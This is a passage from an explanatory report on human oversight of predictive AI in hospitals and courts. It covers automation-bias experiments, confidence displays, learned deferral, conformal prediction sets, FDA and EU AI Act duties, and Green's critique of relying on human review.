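In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people recruited online chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. People still followed some wrong advice, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this most.

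Answering first can also make people too attached to their own answers, as may have happened with the dermatologists who mostly ignored good advice. This design therefore suits tasks where users are about as accurate as the model but make different mistakes. If the model is much more accurate, answering first will mostly lead users to keep their own errors. It also takes time, so a hospital could reserve it for a sample of cases, or for trainees who need practice deciding without help.

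### Showing confidence and explanations

Showing a model's confidence could help users decide when to check its advice more carefully. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) describes a breast-cancer experiment by Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan in which high confidence scores increased clinicians' trust in the system, but also led them to rely on it too much and reduced their diagnostic accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and slowed decisions.

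In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, confidence scores helped people trust the model more in cases where it was more reliable, but didn't make their decisions with the model more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks, because recognising a doubtful answer is of little use to someone who can't find a better one. The better bail judges seem to have had such knowledge.

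A confidence display is useful only if the model's confidence is calibrated at the site. If answers shown with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, a doctor who checks only answers below 80% will check none of them.

In principle, explanations could help a user notice when a model is relying on something irrelevant. A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in written cases. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia based on a patient's age. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

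| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard model with explanation | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanation | 9.1 points lower |

The biased models' explanations highlighted some areas that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have shown that something was wrong. But adding the explanations brought only a 2.3-point improvement, small enough to be due to chance. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Sites therefore can't rely on explanations to protect them from a model's errors.

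### Why fewer overrides do not mean better decisions

Yu and colleagues report that their scoring method reduced overrides of AI diagnoses from 88% to 33% and say that this could improve clinicians' trust. No clinician overrode anything in the study. The researchers gave the records of 6,689 heart and circulation cases from a Boston hospital to Qwen 2.5, an older language model, which produced a diagnosis for each and rated its own confidence and the clarity of its reasoning. A formula then decided which diagnoses to "override":

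score = (weight × confidence) + (weight × similarity) + (weight × length)

*Similarity* measures how close the AI's diagnosis is to the one in the patient's record. A diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters gets full marks for *length*. A case counts as an override if its total score is below a threshold.

The override rate fell from 88% to 33% as the researchers repeatedly adjusted the thresholds and other settings. They did not show that the accepted diagnoses were more often correct. A lower threshold would reduce overrides even if every diagnosis stayed the same.

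The formula can also accept a poor diagnosis. When the language model rated its reasoning as clear, the weights were 0.5 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity to the recorded diagnosis and 0.2 for length, and the threshold was 0.55. A diagnosis with the highest possible confidence, the preferred length and a similarity of only 0.1 would score 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.73 and be accepted.

The study's other main finding has the same flaw. The formula overrode 99.3% of diagnoses with a stated confidence of 70–79% and 1.7% of those at 90–99%. Confidence is part of the formula, so this result mostly reflects how the researchers built the formula. In its current form, the method could not work on a new patient, because calculating similarity requires the correct diagnosis. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the formula's overrides with those of physicians.

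A fall in real overrides can be just as misleading. In an invented example, a tool makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and the hospital starts requiring a written reason for each override.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 20) | 15 | 4 |
| Correct recommendations overridden (of 80) | 15 | 8 |
| Total overrides | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong decisions | 5 + 15 = 20 | 16 + 8 = 24 |

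Overrides fall by 60%, from 30 to 12, and wrong decisions rise by 20%. A manager who saw only the override rate would conclude that staff had come to trust the tool. The same fall would have been an improvement if the form had mainly discouraged mistaken overrides.

### What override reasons can reveal

A log of users' reasons for dismissing alerts can still help a hospital find faults in a model, because users notice some faults long before they show up in outcome data. Suppose staff on eight wards dismiss 400 alerts a month and give "recorded values are wrong" as the reason for about four of them. If they choose that reason 22 times in the month after one ward gets new monitors, and 18 of those are on that ward, someone should check the monitors that week.

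A cluster can also point to a group of patients for whom the model performs poorly. If nurses on a cancer ward dismiss most of their alerts with the reason "fever from chemotherapy", the hospital can check whether they were right by using outcomes to measure the PPV for patients having chemotherapy. If the PPV is low, the hospital can set a different threshold for those patients.

Most logs are less useful than this. Users are usually busy and have to complete the form before their next task, so they pick the first option or type a full stop. Options such as "clinical judgement" and "not applicable" fit nearly every case. Users who expect a supervisor or a court to read the log may choose the reason that is easiest to defend. Users may also not know their own reasons, as the interviews with endoscopists suggested. Logs also contain no reasons for decisions that followed the model, or for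 patients the model never flagged.

A short list of reasons that someone could later check works better than a general one:

- The patient is already receiving treatment for this.
- A recorded value is wrong.
- The patient has chosen not to have this treatment.
- I examined the patient and found another cause.

The hospital can check the first three reasons against the record. For the fourth, it can check how many of the patients it was given for later turn out to have the condition. If they have it as often as other flagged patients, the reason does not help identify who is safe to leave untreated. A reviewer can also ask a few users about a recent override while they still remember it, which is likely to reveal more than hundreds of menu choices.

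The log also has to record what the user saw. The researchers in Allegheny County could study the faulty scores only because they knew which score the screener had been shown. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the model's confidence, its explanation, the threshold and the final decision. The log should also include the software version, since an update can change a patient's score even when the data are the same.

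### Learned deferral

In all the designs described so far, a person can, at least in principle, see each recommendation before it takes effect. In *deferral*, the software first decides which cases to answer itself and which to hand to an expert. In *learned deferral*, or learning to defer, it learns from past cases which ones to hand over.

The rule is to hand over a case when

expert's chance of being right − cost of asking > model's chance of being right

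The weight given to expert review has the same units as the chances of error. A weight of 0.02 means the site would accept two extra errors per 100 cases to save the expert from reviewing them.

Handing over the cases where a person is more likely than the model to be right is different from handing over every case where the model's prediction is uncertain. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about a blurred X-ray and the radiologist has a 55% chance, asking her gains nothing. But if the model has a 90% chance of being right about a possible fracture and she has a 97% chance, the system should ask her, even though the model's prediction is fairly certain.

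To learn the rule, the developers need past cases with the inputs, the correct answer and the expert's answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a standard method in which the model has one output for each possible answer and another for "defer". Training raises the output for the correct answer in every case and raises "defer" in cases where the expert was right. For a new case, the system chooses the option with the highest output. The expert may know things the model's inputs leave out, such as how the patient looks, and the method can learn that she does better on such cases even without that information.

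#### How the rule fails at a new site

The rule depends on two estimates, and both can be wrong at a new site. Suppose a model moves to a hospital where a concept shift has made it less accurate but no less confident. For a certain kind of case, the figures are:

| | Used by the rule | True at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of being right | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Expert's chance of being right | 0.85 | 0.85 |
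| Expert's chance less the cost of asking (0.02) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Decision | Keep the case | Hand it over |

In 1,000 such cases, the model makes 300 errors and the expert would have made 150. Even if the burden of asking the expert is counted as 20 errors, not asking leaves the hospital worse off by the equivalent of 130 errors. With an ordinary alert, a clinician might have noticed and overridden some of the model's errors, but here she never sees the cases.

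The hospital can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of the cases the model keeps. If it checks 50 and the model is right on 70% of them, the standard error is about 0.065, so the result is roughly three standard errors below the model's stated confidence of 90%. A sample of 50 is therefore enough to show a problem of this size, as long as the hospital can establish the correct answers. It can then recalibrate the model's confidence on local data, and the rule will start handing these cases to people.

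The estimate of the expert's accuracy can fail in the same way. A system trained with specialists at a teaching hospital may use an estimate that the person receiving its cases is right 85% of the time. If a small hospital has a junior doctor on call who is right 65% of the time, the system will hand her cases that the model would have been more likely to get right.

#### Experts who change or are new to the system

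Experts' accuracy can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their method uses an expert's recent record of right and wrong answers when deciding which cases to hand to her, so it can hand over fewer when the record suggests she is tired.

They first tested the method on sorting small pictures into ten categories, with simulated experts based on three real people whose accuracy had changed during a session. Overall accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with a rule that ignored time. When they replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

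In a chest X-ray test with a simulated expert who tired over a working week, average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836. Mou and colleagues exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain would probably be smaller with real radiologists. The simulated expert was also equally accurate on easy and hard images, whereas a tired radiologist may mainly miss subtle findings.

Most of the improvement on the small pictures came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. Removing all feedback on the expert's answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Relying on that pattern is a weakness when moving to a new site, where shifts and breaks may differ. Feedback helped more when an expert's accuracy fell unexpectedly, but its largest reported contribution was only 0.58 points.

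A further difficulty is that the system learns how well an expert is doing only when it gives her a case. If it stops giving her cases because she is tired, it gets no evidence that she has recovered. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, deal with this by choosing an option at random in some cases. Their method also allows for experts who come and go, such as doctors on different shifts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, its average loss per case approaches that of the best rule in hindsight. In a hospital, though, choosing at random would sometimes send a patient to the option that the system rates as worse.

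*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) proposes a method that builds a profile of an expert who is new to the system from a few examples of her decisions. A new doctor could label a small set of past cases before her first shift, and the system would adjust which cases it sends her.

Other methods change what happens around the handover. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct an expert's predictable errors after she answers. If a forecaster always predicts temperatures that are two degrees too high, the system can subtract two degrees and still benefit from asking her. The method assumes that asking does not affect the outcome, which is true of the weather but often false in medicine, where a doctor who is asked about a patient may also treat them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional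 Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses both which expert to ask and what information to obtain for that expert.

All of these 2026 papers tested their methods with existing datasets, simulated data or simulated experts, not on live decisions. Mou and colleagues say that tests with real clinicians are necessary before any high-stakes use, and warn that records of experts' accuracy could be used to monitor individual workers.

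### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

A model that *abstains* gives no answer and leaves the case to the usual process, without estimating whether a person would do better. The simplest rule is to abstain when the model's confidence is below a cut-off. A hospital might choose the cut-off so that the model is right in 95% of the cases it answers. That figure holds only for patients like those used to choose the cut-off. After a concept shift, a model can be confident but wrong, as in the deferral example, and the rule won't make it abstain.

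A model can also abstain when the inputs look unlike the development data, as with the filter that Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed for heart-valve patients. Such a filter can detect a patient with an unusual combination of diseases or an image in an unexpected format, but not a concept shift in which familiar-looking patients have a different risk. Abstention also moves work to staff, and a new site will usually have more unfamiliar cases than the developers' hospital, so a silent test should count these cases.

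### Prediction sets

Instead of abstaining, a model can give several possible answers. A *prediction set* is a list of diagnoses built to include the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, works with any model that gives a probability to each diagnosis:

1. The analyst collects cases with known diagnoses that the model did not learn from, for example 99 of them.
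2. For each case, she calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A large result means that the model did badly.
3. She sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, since 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.80, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20.

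If the model gives a breathless patient a 55% chance of pneumonia, 30% of heart failure and 15% of a blood clot in the lung, the set is pneumonia and heart failure. A set with one diagnosis is a clear recommendation, while a set with five means the model can't narrow down the cause.

The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it requires the new patients to come from the same population as the 99 patients. It is also an average over all patients. If 10% of patients have a disease, the sets could include the correct diagnosis for only 63% of them and 93% of the others, and still average 90%. With the same model and the same rates, the average would fall to 81% at a specialist clinic where 40% of patients have the disease.

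Whether an analyst can restore the guarantee depends on the kind of shift:

| Shift | Ordinary guarantee | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: a different mix of patients | Lapses | Give more weight to the known cases that resemble the new site's patients |
| Prevalence shift: the disease is more or less common | Lapses | Calculate a separate cut-off for each diagnosis |
| Concept shift: the same inputs carry a different risk | Lapses | Collect new cases with known diagnoses at the site |

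Weighting the original cases to match the new site works only if the analyst knows how the mix of patients differs and the original cases include every kind of patient at the new site. Setting a separate cut-off for each diagnosis requires enough known cases of each, which are hard to find for rare diseases.

Collecting local cases works for all three shifts, as long as the site doesn't change again afterwards. It doesn't require retraining the model, so even a small hospital could do it. But the 90% is also an average over the different samples the analyst might have drawn, so with only 99 cases, the share of later patients whose set includes the correct diagnosis could plausibly be from about 83% to 95%.

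## Legal duties of monitoring and human oversight

Hospitals that test a model on their own patients before using it usually do so voluntarily. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places most of the duties for a sepsis tool on its maker. European Union law also places duties on hospitals, but the main ones don't begin until August 2028. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

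| Rule | Who must act | Testing required at a new site | Tools outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA conditions for sepsis software (since April 2024) | Maker | None by the hospital; the maker must assess accuracy in real use | Software that meets all four conditions of a 2016 exemption |
| FDA plans for updates (optional) | Maker | Whatever the plan specifies | Changes that the plan doesn't cover |
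| US disclosure rule for health records (since January 2025) | Developer of the record system | None | Models that a hospital built itself or bought separately |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Vendor and user organisation | A check that the input data suit the tool's purpose | Lower-risk tools, and many older tools whose design hasn't changed |
| EU duty on AI literacy (since February 2025, relaxed in July 2026) | Vendor and user organisation | None | Software that isn't AI |

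### Which clinical software the FDA regulates

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device under US law. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but its four conditions come from the statute. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcription of the document, exempt software must meet all of them:

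1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors or laboratory instruments.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

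In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall for manufacturers, officials explained that a sepsis alarm does not qualify because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. The FDA expects automation bias to be worse when staff have to act quickly. Little direct evidence supports this, but a nurse with no time to open the chart can't check the software's reasoning.

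Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance argued that it added conditions with no basis in the statute and so held back new tools, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the more permissive 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single output, such as a score for long-term heart risk, if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA would still oversee software that scores the risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

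Tools for slower decisions can also do harm when their risk estimates are wrong. An American heart-risk model as badly calibrated as NICE Framingham could probably reach clinics without the FDA checking its estimates. The guidance recommends that makers describe their development data and validation results so that clinicians can judge whether the patients studied resemble their own. A doctor could learn from this that nobody has tested the model on patients like hers, but not whether its estimates are accurate at her clinic.

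### One sepsis tool under the US rules

Many AI tools for sepsis have run in hospitals without FDA review, MedCity News (2026) reports. In April 2024 the FDA (2024) authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the company Prenosis, and set conditions for all software of the same type. The maker must:

- test the software on representative patients whose data it did not use for training, and report results by study site and demographic group;
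- show that the intended users can use it safely and interpret its results correctly;
- describe the test patients in the labelling, along with situations in which the software may perform worse;
- monitor accuracy in real use, look for the causes of any change, and have a procedure for telling users how well the software currently performs.

The FDA (2026) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device on 30 April 2026, after finding it substantially equivalent to the ImmunoScore. The ImmunoScore gives a single score for a patient whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. The new device monitors adults throughout their hospital stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and shows the message "Sepsis Risk High" in the patient's record. It uses 115 inputs, compared with the ImmunoScore's 22. Sepsis is rarer among all adult patients than among those already suspected of having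 it, so a hospital can't use the ImmunoScore's positive predictive value to estimate how many false alarms the new device will produce.

The company has not validated the software for children, patients in labour or maternity units, people who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or trauma patients who are not yet stable. A hospital would need to account for those limits when configuring the alerts. Founder Suchi Saria told MedCity News that the company had spent years working with the FDA on issues including the definition of sepsis, missed cases and alert fatigue.

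None of this requires the hospital to run a silent test. It also leaves a practical gap in monitoring, because the FDA's conditions bind the maker but the hospital holds the records of patients' outcomes. The maker and the hospital have to settle in their contract who supplies those outcomes, who checks them, and who can switch the alerts off. The FDA told Bayesian Health that it does not evaluate contract terms on liability.

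Hospitals have some federal duties of their own. They must report deaths that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, and report serious injuries to the maker. When a device misses a case of sepsis, its part in the harm is easy to overlook because the patient was already ill. A 2024 civil-rights rule also required hospitals that receive federal funds, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule does not prescribe an accuracy test.

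### Updates, real-world performance and disclosure

In 2022 Congress allowed device makers to have future updates approved in advance through what the FDA calls a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, final since December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. A plan can cover versions that differ between sites, so the maker of a sepsis model could agree with the FDA in advance how it would retrain the model on each hospital's records and how accurate each version must be before release.

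Bayesian Health's clearance did not include such a plan. To retrain its model for one hospital, the company would have to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, it would need a new application, and the first one took nearly 14 months. Either way, it would have to review, approve and document the change. A plan agreed in advance would save a lot of time when a model is losing accuracy.

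The FDA has done less about how devices perform after installation. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties, so the strongest requirement for a sepsis tool is still the monitoring plan in the 2024 order.

Another federal rule covers models that come with electronic health record systems. Since January 2025, developers of certified systems have had to show users 31 items of information about each predictive model they supply, including the development data, the intended use, tests of validity and fairness, and plans for updates. Developers do not have to carry out an external validation, and they can state that such results are unavailable. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements.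 A hospital should check the outcome before relying on the list to choose a model.

### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act covers AI used in areas such as medicine, employment, credit and law enforcement. Its main duties concern systems it classes as high-risk and were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators said the main reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Vendors that follow the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

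If Bayesian Health sold its software in Europe, the software would probably count as high-risk, because most diagnostic software needs an outside assessment under medical-device law. From August 2028, the company would have to design the software so that people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop it. The company would also have to collect and analyse data on the software's performance throughout its life.

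The hospital would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the software, and keep its logs for at least six months. If it had reason to think the software posed a risk to patients, it would have to suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It would also have to check that any input data it controlled were relevant and sufficiently representative. That check might reveal monitors with incompatible readings, but it would not reveal a concept shift.

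A hospital that retrains a high-risk system locally can become its legal provider and take on the vendor's duties if the retraining is a substantial modification. Changes that the vendor planned and included in the original assessment do not count. Before retraining, the hospital should therefore settle with the vendor whether the assessment covers it.

#### Exceptions and duties that already apply

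A vendor that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives vendors a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged, even when monitoring suggests that it needs updating. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

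The European Union has also allowed the Commission to limit some of the Act's duties where product law gives equal protection. The Commission can limit vendors' duties on human oversight, but not the article containing most of the hospital's duties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices to a section of the Act's list of product laws where most of the Act does not apply directly. The July 2026 regulation made that move for machinery but not for medical devices.

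For now, hospitals and vendors must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The original duty was to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as possible. The new text does not require them to guarantee any particular level, so a hospital could comply without showing that its nurses can recognise a wrong alert. Medical-device law already requires makers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act's monitoring article has not been postponed, but it concerns high-risk systems and probably has little effect until the rules defining those systems apply. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

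Compensation is a separate question from regulatory compliance. New EU product-liability rules make manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, even without proof of negligence. The rules leave hospitals responsible for negligent care.

### Courts that relied on judges' discretion

American bail and sentencing tools fall outside the FDA's rules. Two state supreme courts have allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing because the judge keeps discretion, as Green recounts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court let trial judges decide how much weight to give a score.

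In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that using COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of rearrest, at sentencing violated due process, partly because the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld his sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

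The court also ordered that judges receive written warnings with the score, including that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. The court therefore recognised the problems of transfer and drift, but it did not make local validation a condition of using the score. If nobody has measured the size of the score's error, a judge who reads the warning cannot correct for it.

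### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, policies and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong and improve decisions by overriding it, and that people mostly lack this ability.

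Green argues that agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging a prediction is harder than making one. Judging is not always harder for people who know something the model doesn't, as the better bail judges seem to have done. But an oversight rule that only requires a person to be present does not ensure that she has such knowledge.

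Green's second objection is that oversight can make a bad tool acceptable. If an agency would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, he thinks it should improve or abandon the algorithm. Promising that someone will check the results lets the agency avoid that decision. He finds the same problem in *Loomis*, because a score is useful only if it changes sentences, which is the influence the court was worried about. The ruling is less restrictive than this suggests, since it allowed scores to inform matters such as supervision in the community. But it still assumed that judges could keep a score's influence within those limits.

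Oversight can also shift blame from the people who chose the tool to the people who use it. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Medical software could lead to a similar dispute. The FDA requires labelling for sepsis tools to state that the output should not be the sole basis for a decision. The advice is sensible, but a vendor could use it to deflect blame for a missed case, even if its model had performed badly for months.

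#### What institutions would have to show

Green would make the agency justify the tool before adopting it, in two stages. First, the agency would publish a written case that the use is acceptable, that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the decision, and that the proposed oversight works. Evidence on oversight would come from experiments, first with lay people and then with the professionals who would use the tool. The agency would also plan how to monitor the professionals' decisions after adoption. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the case and could reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a comparable process, in which city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

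The FDA's conditions for sepsis software come closest to requiring an experiment. The maker must show that users can operate the software and interpret its results, but not that their decisions improve. From December 2027, the AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects of many standalone high-risk systems on people's rights before first using them. The assessment must describe the human oversight, but the Act does not require an experiment to show that the oversight works.

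### Replies to Green

Some argue that human review protects rights even when it does not improve accuracy. Reuben Binns, whose work Green cites, argues that individual justice requires human judgement about a person's particular circumstances. EU data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Green answers that a right to request review burdens people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. An official who sees only the score can't take a person's circumstances into account, so the case for review is strongest when the person affected can present new facts to someone with authority to act on them.

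People can also catch faults that nobody thought to test for. Allegheny County's screeners noticed wrong scores caused by a fault in the live system, which a study on stored records could easily have missed. Green acknowledges this case but gives more weight to studies in which errors misled experts. His proposal would require the county to find out whether the screeners can do the job it has given them. It does not call for removing them, so the county could still rely on them to catch unexpected faults.

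A more serious difficulty for small organisations is gathering enough decisions to find out whether a tool helps. Suppose a tool raises users' accuracy from 69% to 74%, as one did for the endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' study. A simple trial would need about 1,270 independent decisions with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Having the same people judge the same cases both ways would reduce the number, but a rural hospital or small county might still take years to reach it. Concern about such burdens already influences the law. The European Union cited the cost to smaller enterprises when it relaxed the AI literacy duty.

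Green would reserve his full process for high-stakes government decisions, which reduces the burden. Vendors or groups of hospitals could also run the larger experiments together, as they can with validation studies. Each site would still need to check that its staff have as much time and information as the people in the experiment. A county that copied Allegheny's tool but gave its screeners no access to family records could not expect them to notice the errors that Allegheny's screeners noticed.
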